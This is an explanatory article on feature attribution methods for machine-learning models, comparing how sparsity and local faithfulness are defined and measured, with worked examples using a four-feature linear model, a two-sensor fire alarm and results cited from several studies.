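# Sparsity and Local Faithfulness as Criteria for Feature Attribution Methods

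## Feature attributions and the two criteria

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input mattered. For example, if a hospital uses a model to estimate the risk of death for patients in critical care, an attribution for one patient scores that patient's age, blood pressure, and the other items in the record. A doctor can compare the high-scoring items with medical knowledge, and a developer can check for signs that the model relies on something it should not, such as a patient's ID number.

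Dozens of methods produce such scores, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. Arguments about which method to prefer often use two criteria, sparsity and local faithfulness. An attribution is sparse if only a few features carry all or nearly all of the score. It is locally faithful if its scores agree with the model's behaviour near the input being explained. Local faithfulness is also called local fidelity.

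### Models, inputs and scores

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), a list of d feature values, and returns one number, the prediction f(x). For a classifier, that number is usually the probability or raw score of one class, and each class needs its own explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a vector φ(f, x) with d entries, one score per feature. Positive scores usually mean that a feature raised the prediction, and negative scores that it lowered the prediction. An explainer is a method that produces this vector for a given model and input.

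The scores depend on both the model and the input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes global methods, which give a feature such as age one score for the whole model, from local methods, which give it a separate score for each patient. Sparsity and local faithfulness, as defined above, are criteria for local methods.

Most explainers belong to one of two families. A gradient-based explainer computes its scores from the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its inputs, which measure how fast the prediction changes as each feature changes slightly. It needs only one or a few forward and backward passes through the model, but the model must be differentiable.

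A perturbation-based explainer alters or removes features, runs the model again and measures how the output changes. It can work without access to the model's internals, but it slows down as the number of features grows. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that it can take hours for a single image.

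A model that takes d numbers as input cannot run on d − 1, so an explainer "removes" a feature by replacing its value with another, called the reference value or baseline. Common choices are zero and the feature's average over the data. Many gradient-based explainers also need a baseline, because they measure a feature's effect relative to what the model would have returned without it.

### Why few features, and why near the input

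*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues for both criteria. It introduced LIME, a perturbation-based method that approximates the model around one input with a small linear surrogate. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check these three items against her medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction.

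Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to see why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. The problem is how much a reader can take in, so it applies even to linear models, which people often describe as inherently interpretable. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use the number of non-zero weights as their simplest measure of an explanation's complexity.

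Some evidence from users suggests that shorter explanations are better. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 lay people to estimate a model's output. When the weights were displayed, participants did better with a model that had two input features than with one that had eight. This result has limited scope, since estimating a linear model's output is simple arithmetic and two terms are easier to add than eight. The same paper also describes a study of primary care physicians diagnosing balance disorders, in which users who saw the fuller explanation relied on the system too much. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) concludes more generally that an incomplete explanation may serve people better than a complete one if they can understand it properly.

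The other criterion is local faithfulness. An explanation would have to describe a complex model completely to match it perfectly, so Ribeiro and colleagues require only that it correspond to how the model behaves near the input. It may fail elsewhere. Consider a model of property prices that relies heavily on garden size for houses but ignores it for flats. An attribution for a flat should give garden size a score of zero, even though that score would be badly wrong for the house next door.

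Either criterion is easy to satisfy on its own. An explainer that picks ten features at random is as sparse as any other ten-feature explainer, and Ribeiro and colleagues used this procedure as a baseline in their experiments. If a classifier uses ten of the 200 different words in a review, ten words drawn at random will include an average of 0.5 words that the classifier uses, but a reader cannot tell this from the length of the list.

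At the other extreme, the full model is a faithful explanation of itself, both near the input and everywhere else. But a printout of a deep network's parameters wouldn't help anyone understand the network, even though it loses no information. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the explainer SHAP, argues that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, while a deep network is too hard to understand to serve as its own explanation and needs a simpler approximation.

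How much faithfulness to give up for a shorter list of features depends on the reader. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast two people looking at the same loan decision. The rejected applicant may want only the main factors, to know what to change. A compliance officer checking for illegal use of gender or race needs every feature that played a part, however small, because an attribution that omits minor features could hide a violation. In their simulations, the value of sparsity depended on how much mental effort the user could spend, and they report that tests with real users supported this finding.

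### Weights and contributions

A model with four features is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let

f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0x₄

and take the input x = (0.1, 1, 1, 1), with zero as the reference value for every feature. The prediction is 0.3 − 2 + 0.1 + 0 = −1.6.

There are two natural ways to score the features, and they give different rankings without either being wrong. A feature's weight is its coefficient, which measures how much the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. The weights are (3, −2, 0.1, 0), so x₁ ranks first by absolute size. A feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value, which is the amount the feature added to the actual prediction. The contributions are (0.3, −2, 0.1, 0), so x₂ ranks first by absolute size, and x₁ contributes little because its value is small.

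Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same point with investments. A model predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the weights and choose the second investment. But if the investor has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. Terms for this distinction vary. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the first quantity (the weight) sensitivity and the second (the contribution) saliency. Ancona and colleagues call scores of the first type local and scores of the second type global, although those words more commonly distinguish explanations of one input from explanations of the whole model.

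Contributions also depend on the reference value, which is easy to forget when it is zero and drops out of the formula. For a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its reference. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) derives this form for one version of SHAP, with the feature's mean as the reference. If the reference were 1 for every feature in the four-feature example, the contributions would become (−2.7, 0, 0, 0). With the same model and input, x₁ would now account for the whole difference between this prediction and the reference prediction of 1.1, and x₂, which dominated before, would have a score of zero. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the reference is among the assumptions they want every study to report.

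The example also shows how the two criteria can conflict. The full weight vector reproduces the model exactly at every input. Dropping x₃ gives the sparser vector (3, −2, 0, 0), which predicts −1.7 instead of −1.6 and leaves out the effect of changing x₃. The gain in sparsity is worth this loss for most purposes, but not for the compliance officer if x₃ records the applicant's gender. A vector that gives all its score to x₄ is even sparser, but it is useless to everyone because the output does not depend on x₄.

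### Testing explainers on models with known features

Anyone can check these scores against the formula. But a large neural network has no formula short enough to read. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) argues that if researchers could extract the true importance of each feature from a black-box model, they would not need an explainer.

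One way around this is to create a dataset in which certain features determine the outcome, train a network on it, and check whether the explainer identifies those features. But the network may have learned something else, so if the explainer identifies the "wrong" features, the error could be in either the network or the explainer. Akhavan Rahnama calls this ambiguity the blame problem. Explaining a simple model avoids it, because the correct answer comes from the model itself rather than a guess about what it learned.

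Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in this way. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, limiting them to at most ten features per prediction. The features that such a model is known to use for a given input form the gold set, which a good explainer should recover. This is close to a minimum demand. Explainers define importance differently, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that under any definition an explanation is bad if it highlights features that the model ignores completely.

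Calling a feature "truly relevant" can mean that the model uses it at all, that the model uses it for this input, or that it carries information about the outcome in the world. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, call a feature that is relevant in the second sense locally active. A feature can be relevant in one sense but not another. A model that uses garden size to price houses may ignore it when pricing a flat, and Haufe and colleagues show that the best possible linear model can put weight on a feature that has no statistical relation to the outcome.

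Recall and precision measure how well an explainer recovers the gold set. If F is the set of features the explainer names and G is the gold set, recall is |F ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold set that the explainer names. Precision is |F ∩ G| / |F|, the share of the named features that belong to the gold set. In the four-feature example, the gold set is {x₁, x₂, x₃}, and some possible answers score as follows.

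| Features named | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 1/3 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2/3 | 1 |
| x₂, x₄ | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1 | 3/4 |

An explainer that names every feature always gets perfect recall, which is why Zhou and colleagues use both precision and recall. Ribeiro and colleagues reported only recall in their gold-set test, with explanations of up to ten features. If a decision tree used four words to classify a review, an explanation with those four words and six irrelevant ones would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4. Recall alone would not distinguish it from an explanation with only the four words.

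Both measures also ignore order, sign and size. An explainer that names only x₁, the feature with the largest weight, and one that names only x₂, the feature with the largest contribution, each have a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 1. Tests that compare the scores themselves must treat either the weights or the contributions as correct. Some use the weights, but Akhavan Rahnama objects that a model's weights are the same for every input and so describe the model globally. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) instead takes its true scores from the log odds of logistic regression and naive Bayes. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. In a logistic regression they are a weighted sum like the one above, so each feature's contribution is its term in the sum.

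The choice can also change the gold set. If x₃ were 0 instead of 1, its weight would still be 0.1 but its contribution would be zero, and whether the model "uses" x₃ for that input would be a matter of definition. This is very common in text, because most of the words in a classifier's vocabulary are absent from any given review.

A drawback of testing explainers on simple models is that nobody needs an explainer for them. Akhavan Rahnama warns that success on a logistic regression does not establish success on the black-box models these methods are meant to explain. Failure is more informative, because an explainer that cannot find the three active terms in a four-term sum gives a user little reason to trust it on a network with millions of parameters.

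## How sparsity is measured and what it costs

There are several ways to measure how sparse an attribution is. For a model with four features, the attribution b = (1, 0, 0, 0) is sparser than a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) by any sensible measure. But the common measures differ in how they treat small scores and in how they change when the model has more features.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the number of non-zero scores, which is 4 for a and 1 for b. It works well for explainers that set scores to exactly zero. But a tiny score counts as much as a large one, so (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has the same count as an even split. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider the count completely inappropriate for noisy data. Attributions are often noisy because many explainers estimate scores from random samples, which rarely gives an exact zero.

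The usual fix is to count only scores above a threshold, but the count then depends largely on the threshold. For example, *a* has three scores above 0.1, two above 0.2 and one above 0.4. The count also depends on the units. If the model returns percentages instead of probabilities, every score becomes 100 times larger, and all four scores in *a* exceed 0.1. Defining the threshold as a share of the total score removes the dependence on units, but someone still has to choose the share.

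The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, needs no threshold. Take the absolute values of the d scores, sort them from smallest to largest as c₍₁₎, …, c₍d₎, and compute

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σⱼ cⱼ) × (d − k + ½) / d

The index is 0 if all scores are equal and 1 − 1/d if one feature has the whole score. For a, the sorted shares 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 are multiplied by 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, respectively. The products add up to 0.3125, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.3125 = 0.375. For b, G is 0.75, the highest possible value with four features.

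Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy instead. They divide the absolute scores by their sum to get shares p₁, …, p_d, and define the complexity of the attribution as −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Lower values mean a sparser attribution. The entropy is about 1.14 nats for a and 0 for b. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally weighted features, which is about 3.1 for a.

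| Attribution | Non-zero scores | Gini index | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 0 | 1.39 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) | 4 | 0.375 | 1.14 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.69 | 1.14 |

The last row is vector *a* with four irrelevant features added. The count and the entropy stay the same, but the Gini index rises from 0.375 to 0.69. Hurley and Rickard consider this desirable. Of the fifteen measures they compared, only the Gini index met all six of their criteria, which include that adding zeros should increase sparsity and that duplicating the whole vector should leave sparsity unchanged.

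Four of those criteria come from the study of wealth and fit explanations less well. A reader's effort depends on how many features the explanation names, not on how many it leaves out. An attribution split evenly over 100 of 1,000 features has a Gini index of 0.9, so it counts as sparser than b, even though b names only one. It is therefore safest to compare Gini values only between attributions over the same total number of features.

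None of these measures depends on the sign of a score or on which feature receives it. They can also penalise averaging several explainers, a common way to reduce noise. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest possible entropy for two features. Their own method for combining explainers moves towards the average only as long as the entropy falls.

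### Sparse models, sparse attributions and short lists

A sparse model has few non-zero weights, or few splits if it is a decision tree, while a sparse attribution has few sizeable scores for one input. Neither implies the other. A spam filter may have non-zero weights for 50,000 words, but an email with twelve different words has at most twelve non-zero contributions if absent words count as zero. A credit model that uses only ten of 500 available features is sparse, but if all ten contribute equally to a decision, a reader has to take in all ten.

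A top-K list shows the K largest scores of an attribution that may be dense, and cutting the list changes only what the reader sees. A list of three features looks the same whether the remaining features scored zero or held 60% of the total. Printing the share left out would distinguish these cases with almost no extra work.

Reducing an attribution to its top features can also change which explanation looks better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers commonly use attributions to select a subset of features, but that faithfulness tests for scores and for subsets can rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders. A full attribution can therefore test well even if its top three features are a poor explanation.

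### What a cut-off loses

How much of the score a cut-off loses depends on how widely the model's effects are spread across features. If the top two features account for 80% of the score, keeping only those two loses 20%. If 100 features contribute about 0.01 each, keeping the top ten loses 90%, and which ten are kept depends on tiny differences.

A sparse explanation can be more misleading when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose the contributions are (1, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4). They add up to −0.2, so the features together lowered the prediction. A list with only the top feature shows the one that raised the prediction and omits the three that lowered it.

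Top-K sufficiency is one way to measure the loss. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines it as the model's score for its predicted class on the full input, minus its score for that class when only the top K features remain. Computing this for every K shows how much each further feature adds.

Recent curves of this kind don't identify a K that works everywhere. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots fidelity against the number of features kept per label on five datasets. It compares FLEX, an explainer that scores all features and keeps the K largest, with decision trees and lasso models that select features as they are fitted. The trees had a small advantage on two datasets where a single feature dominates. FLEX's fidelity rose as K grew, and the paper concludes that the choice of K is inconsequential for FLEX. That holds if the concern is making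 K too large, but a rising curve also means that shorter lists have lower fidelity. The comparison also favours FLEX because the paper measured FLEX's fidelity on the instances used to fit it, but tested the trees and lasso models on new ones.

The curve can be uneven and can even fall in places. *CID* (2025), which tests a feature-importance measure on diabetes and heart-disease data, attributes these drops to interactions between features, correlations and non-linearities in the model.

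When features interact, a single ranking may not give the best top-K list for every K, because the best pair of features may not include the best single feature. Consider f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + 2x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with zero as the reference value. If only one feature keeps its value and the others are set to zero, x₃ is the best choice and gives an output of 2. If two features keep their values, x₁ and x₂ are the best choice and give 3, while any pair that includes x₃ gives 2.

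Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, make this condition precise. They study a common test of faithfulness that adds features in ranked order and averages the quality of the output over all steps, and so over every K. They prove that the ranking with the best average also gives the best subset of every size if the best subsets are nested, meaning each contains the next smaller one. Their explainer is a neural network that learns to rank features for all list lengths at once. Each training step draws K at random and measures how well the top K features preserve the model's output.

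### Correlated features and the lasso

Correlated features can split a score between them. Suppose a dataset records salary both per month and per year, and an explainer gives each version a score of 0.2 and age a score of 0.25. Age ranks first, even though the two salary features have a combined score of 0.4.

The lasso fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, λ Σ|wⱼ|, on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes the lasso popular both for training sparse models and for fitting sparse surrogates. When features are correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest.

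Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value and the outcome is 2x₁. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give identical predictions and have the same penalty, 2λ, so the lasso doesn't favor any of them. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that with identical features any such division of the weight is equally good. A penalty on squared weights would favor (1, 1), because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Their elastic net combines this penalty with the lasso's, so strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together, which makes the list of selected features longer.

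When features are highly correlated but not identical, the choice between them depends on small chance variations in the data. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for a simple case in which a hidden variable drives the outcome and the dataset contains two equally noisy copies of that variable and a third, weaker feature. As the penalty falls from a high value, the lasso first picks one of the two copies, each with equal probability. It usually picks the weaker feature next, because the first copy already explains most of what the second could.

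Refitting the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeping the features it selects most often can make the problem worse instead of fixing it. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations with ten copies of an important hidden variable, ten weaker but useful features and 80 noise features. The copies split the selections between them, so they ranked below many of the weaker features. Faletto and Bien propose counting how often the lasso picks any member of a correlated group, which avoids this splitting. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) proposes adjusting the penalty for each feature to address the instability, because the lasso may fail to distinguish relevant features from an irrelevant one that is highly correlated with them.

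The effect on an explanation depends on where the lasso is used. If the explained model was trained with the lasso, the model uses one copy and ignores the other. An attribution that names only the copy it uses is correct about the model, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the ignored copy is unrelated to the outcome.

When the lasso fits a surrogate, the relevant correlation between features is the one in the neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which the explainer fits the surrogate. Altering x₁ and x₂ independently makes it possible to tell which one the model responds to. This isn't possible if the explainer draws only realistic inputs, in which the two move together, so the lasso may select the feature that the model ignores.

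Similar arbitrariness affects models that don't use the lasso. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examined how rankings of average feature importance change when developers retrain a model with a different random seed. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that when features are collinear, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features.

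How strongly a model favours one of two equally useful features depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive a score ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. The ratio is about 5 when ρ is 0.9. For the lasso the ratio is infinite, because one feature scores zero. For random forests the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but it also makes equally useful features tie, and when a tie falls at the cut-off of a top-K list, there is no good way to choose which feature to include.

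### Limits, penalties and optimised rankings

The simplest way to get a sparse attribution is to fix the number of features, K, in advance. LIME, for example, selects K features with the lasso and then refits their weights without the penalty. The reader knows how long the list will be, but a K of five is too many if the decision depended on one feature and too few if it depended on twelve.

A penalty in the explainer's objective lets the explanation's length vary. The explainer minimises its mismatch with the model plus λ times the complexity of the explanation, so it keeps a feature only if the improvement in the match outweighs the added penalty. Choosing λ is harder than choosing K, the number of features, because λ has no obvious meaning for a reader.

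A lasso penalty also distorts the scores it keeps. In Zou and Hastie's formula for standardised, uncorrelated features, the lasso moves every ordinary least-squares weight towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.4, the weights (3, −2, 0.1, 0) become (2.8, −1.8, 0, 0). A hard limit of K = 2 gives (3, −2, 0, 0), which keeps the same two features without changing their weights.

*Sparseness-Optimized Feature Importance* (Grau and Nápoles, 2024) introduced SOFI, an explainer that ranks features by searching for the removal order that makes the model's performance fall fastest. "Sparseness" here refers to how quickly performance falls, whereas the measures above describe how the scores are distributed.

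In Grau and Nápoles's tests on tabular data, SOFI's rankings produced a steeper fall than those of SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss in performance. On images, SOFI gave sparser explanations than SHAP and two other explainers. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because SOFI optimises the quantity that the tabular test measures.

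The search is also hard because even 20 features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. *Sparseness-optimized feature importance with prior knowledge and reinforcement learning-powered optimization* (2026) acknowledges that SOFI becomes more likely to stop at a local optimum as the number of features grows. The paper extends SOFI by starting from experts' beliefs about which features matter and revising them during the search. The extended method gave sparser explanations than competing methods across 40 tabular datasets, and the expert knowledge helped even when it was imprecise.

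Even a perfect search may not give a unique ranking. *Sparseness-optimized feature importance for time series classification* (2026) proves that the optimal ranking is unique under modularity, an assumption that roughly means feature effects add up without interacting. Without that assumption, several rankings can be equally good, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell that the others exist.

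### Training models to have sparse attributions

Developers can also train a model so that its attributions are concentrated on a few features. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, because it produces a different model with different predictions. But if the new model relies on fewer features, a short list of them can be both accurate and complete.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training, a technique designed for security, encourages sparsity. The model trains on the most damaging change an adversary could make by shifting each feature by up to ε. For a linear classifier, this change lowers the score for the correct class by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Training therefore penalizes every non-zero weight, much as the lasso does. If a feature's association with the label is weaker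 than ε, its weight lowers the score under attack more than it raises it, and training tends to push the weight towards zero.

For models with a single layer, sparse weights lead directly to sparse attributions. Chalasani and colleagues show this for Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based explainer that adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input u to the actual input x. With a single layer, the score of feature i is

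IGᵢ = [f(x) − f(u)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − uⱼ)

so a feature with zero weight gets a zero score. No such formula exists for deep networks, so Chalasani and colleagues tested them by experiment. They trained convolutional networks on three image datasets and logistic regressions on two tabular ones. For each dataset they compared an ordinary model with one trained adversarially and one trained with an L1 penalty, the same penalty on absolute weights that the lasso uses. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of the Integrated Gradients scores, and how much accuracy it cost, relative to the ordinary model.

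| Dataset | Adversarial: Gini gain | Adversarial: accuracy drop | L1: Gini gain | L1: accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (email) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On images, adversarial training produced much larger gains than the L1 penalty, and a version of SHAP gave similar results on the first two datasets. On the tabular data, the methods produced similar gains, and on Spambase the L1 penalty achieved nearly the same gain with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST does not seem small. Some of the gains look modest partly because the baseline attributions were already sparse. For example, most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so their attribution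 scores can be zero even for an ordinary model.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, add the Gini index of the attributions to the training objective. They argue that penalising weights is a poor substitute in deep networks, because a feature with small first-layer weights can still strongly affect the output. An L1 penalty can also favour a less sparse model. It is twice as large for a model that puts a weight of 1 on one feature as for a model that spreads a total weight of 0.5 evenly over 100 features.

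They tested this "sparse attribution prior" by predicting ten-year survival from 35 medical features in data from 13,000 patients. They trained each network on only 100 patients, tuned it on another 100, and repeated the experiment 200 times with new samples. The prior gave more accurate predictions and sparser models than every other penalty they compared, including L1 penalties on the weights and on the gradients. The gain in accuracy is plausible in this setting, because a model with 100 training examples can easily fit noise in features it doesn't need. With plenty of data, sparsity might reduce accuracy.

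The prior also measures sparsity across the dataset rather than within individual explanations. Erion and colleagues first average each feature's absolute score over the dataset and then compute the Gini index of the averages. Suppose a model relies entirely on blood pressure for half of the patients and entirely on age for the other half. Each patient's attribution includes only one feature, but the averages are equal, so the index is 0 if these are the only two features. Such a penalty discourages models from using different features for different people, even when each explanation is as short as possible.

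### Short explanations of models that are not sparse

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures the sparsity of individual decisions instead. Its Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) is the number of features that have to change to flip a yes-or-no decision. Each feature can take only the person's own value or a reference value, such as the average among people who received the opposite decision.

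SEV− starts with the person and counts the fewest features that must change to their reference values to reverse the decision. SEV+ starts with the reference and counts the fewest of the person's values that are enough to produce the decision. In one example, a model rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference is someone with a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Giving the reference person the larger loan is enough to make them high risk, so SEV+ is 1. Giving the applicant the smaller loan doesn't make them low risk unless their housing or education also changes, so SEV− is 2.

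Sun and colleagues computed both values for ordinary models not trained to reduce them. On the German Credit dataset, the average SEV+ was between 1.00 and 1.10 and the average SEV− between 1.29 and 1.74, although most of the models used up to all 20 features. On a dataset for predicting income, a logistic regression with 88% of its weights at zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95, only slightly lower than the 2.30 for one with almost no zero weights. Adding a penalty for high SEV during training brought the average down to 1.00 with no zero weights and a negligible loss of accuracy. Short explanations of this type therefore don't require a sparse model.

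The average SEV− was higher, about 4, on home-equity loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Excluding features that people can't change also makes decisions harder to explain. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and gender from explanations of a model that predicts reoffending, no combination of the remaining features could reverse 34% of the decisions. Training the model for short explanations cut this to 3%, while accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65. They warn that such exclusions can hide bias. A compliance officer looking for illegal use of gender, for example, could miss it.

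Attributions are a poor guide to these minimal changes. On the same reoffending data, Sun and colleagues moved features to their reference values in order of their LIME or SHAP scores until the decision flipped. This took about half of the model's seven features on average, more than the minimum. The attributions aren't necessarily wrong, because they are meant to divide a prediction among the features, while SEV counts the fewest changes that move the prediction across a threshold.

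A low SEV doesn't always mean that few features mattered. Suppose 20 features give an applicant a risk score of 1.0 by adding 0.05 each, the reference person has a score of 0, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.97. Moving any single feature to its reference value lowers the applicant's score to 0.95 and reverses the refusal, so SEV− is 1. But the attribution is spread evenly across the features, with a Gini index of 0. Starting from the reference, all 20 features have to move to the applicant's values to produce the refusal, so SEV+ is 20.

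## How local faithfulness is measured

To measure local faithfulness, an evaluator has to decide which nearby inputs to test and what counts as agreement between the attribution scores and the model. For a simple model, the evaluator can instead compare the features the explanation names with the gold set, meaning the features the model is known to use. For most models, only the outputs are available.

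A small example shows how much depends on these decisions. A fire alarm has two smoke sensors and sounds if either of them detects smoke. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for smoke and 0 for no smoke, the alarm computes

f(x) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Suppose both sensors detect smoke, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. One possible attribution is (0, 0), because the alarm would still have sounded if only one sensor had detected smoke. Another is (0.5, 0.5), because the alarm would not have sounded if neither had, and the sensors are interchangeable.

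### The error of a surrogate

LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a linear surrogate g to the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues measure how unfaithful the surrogate is by its squared error, with more weight on copies close to the original input x:

L = Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered input, D is its distance from x, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An error of zero means the surrogate's formula, including its constant term, reproduces the model's output on every altered input.

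The size of L depends on the units of the output, so many evaluators report the local R² instead:

R² = 1 − Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average output. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than predicting f̄ everywhere. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains models of energy use, averages this figure over all test cases to score LIME.

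A surrogate's squared error can improve while its R² gets worse. If all four possible inputs to the alarm have equal weight, the best surrogate is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, with an average squared error of 0.0625 and an R² of 0.67. If the weight instead falls by a factor of ten for each silent sensor, the best scores drop to about (0.09, 0.09) and the average error to 0.007. The surrogate is now closer to the model, but R² falls to 0.17 because the alarm sounds almost everywhere in this narrower neighbourhood, leaving little variation to explain.

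For smooth models, a narrower neighbourhood usually raises R², because any smooth curve looks straight from close enough. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, confirmed this on a one-dimensional curve, but also found that the scores became less stable between runs of LIME. Their method lets the user set a target R², such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it.

With a very narrow kernel, LIME's scores can be uninformative about the model. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) show a case where LIME gives every feature a score of zero when σ is 0.1 (the default is 0.75). Visani and colleagues describe one possible cause. LIME penalizes large weights during fitting, and when nearly all the samples are too far away to count, the penalty outweighs the error and pushes the scores towards zero.

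Measured faithfulness also depends on the test inputs. An R² computed on the samples used to fit the surrogate tends to be too favourable, particularly when there are many features and few samples. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) tests surrogates on 50,000 generated samples within a fixed radius of the input and reports the root-mean-square error. *Green LIME* (2025) proposes a normalised version of the weighted squared error over a test set, using the same kernel as the explainer. This is fair to each explainer individually, but the errors of explainers with different kernels are then weighted differently.

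### Infidelity

A surrogate has to match the model's outputs, while infidelity concerns only changes in the output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

INFD(φ) = E_I [ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

The vector I is a random change subtracted from the input, and E_I is the average over such changes. The product I·φ is the fall in output that the attribution φ predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

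The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, so it suits weights rather than contributions. In the four-feature linear model, the weights (3, −2, 0.1, 0) have zero infidelity whatever the changes, but the contributions (0.3, −2, 0.1, 0) do not. Changing x₁ from 0.1 to zero lowers the output by 0.3, but with contributions the formula gives a fall of only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Contributions need an adjusted formula, and Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing the two kinds of score.

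This complication doesn't arise for the alarm, because each sensor goes from 1 to 0. The table gives the squared error of both attributions for every possible removal.

| Sensors silenced | Actual fall | Fall predicted by (0, 0) | Squared error | Fall predicted by (0.5, 0.5) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

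If the test silences one sensor at a time, the attribution (0, 0) has an infidelity of 0 and (0.5, 0.5) has 0.25. If it silences both sensors together, (0, 0) has an infidelity of 1 and (0.5, 0.5) has 0. The ranking reverses even though the model, input and formula are the same. If a test mixes the two cases and silences both sensors together 20% of the time, the attributions tie.

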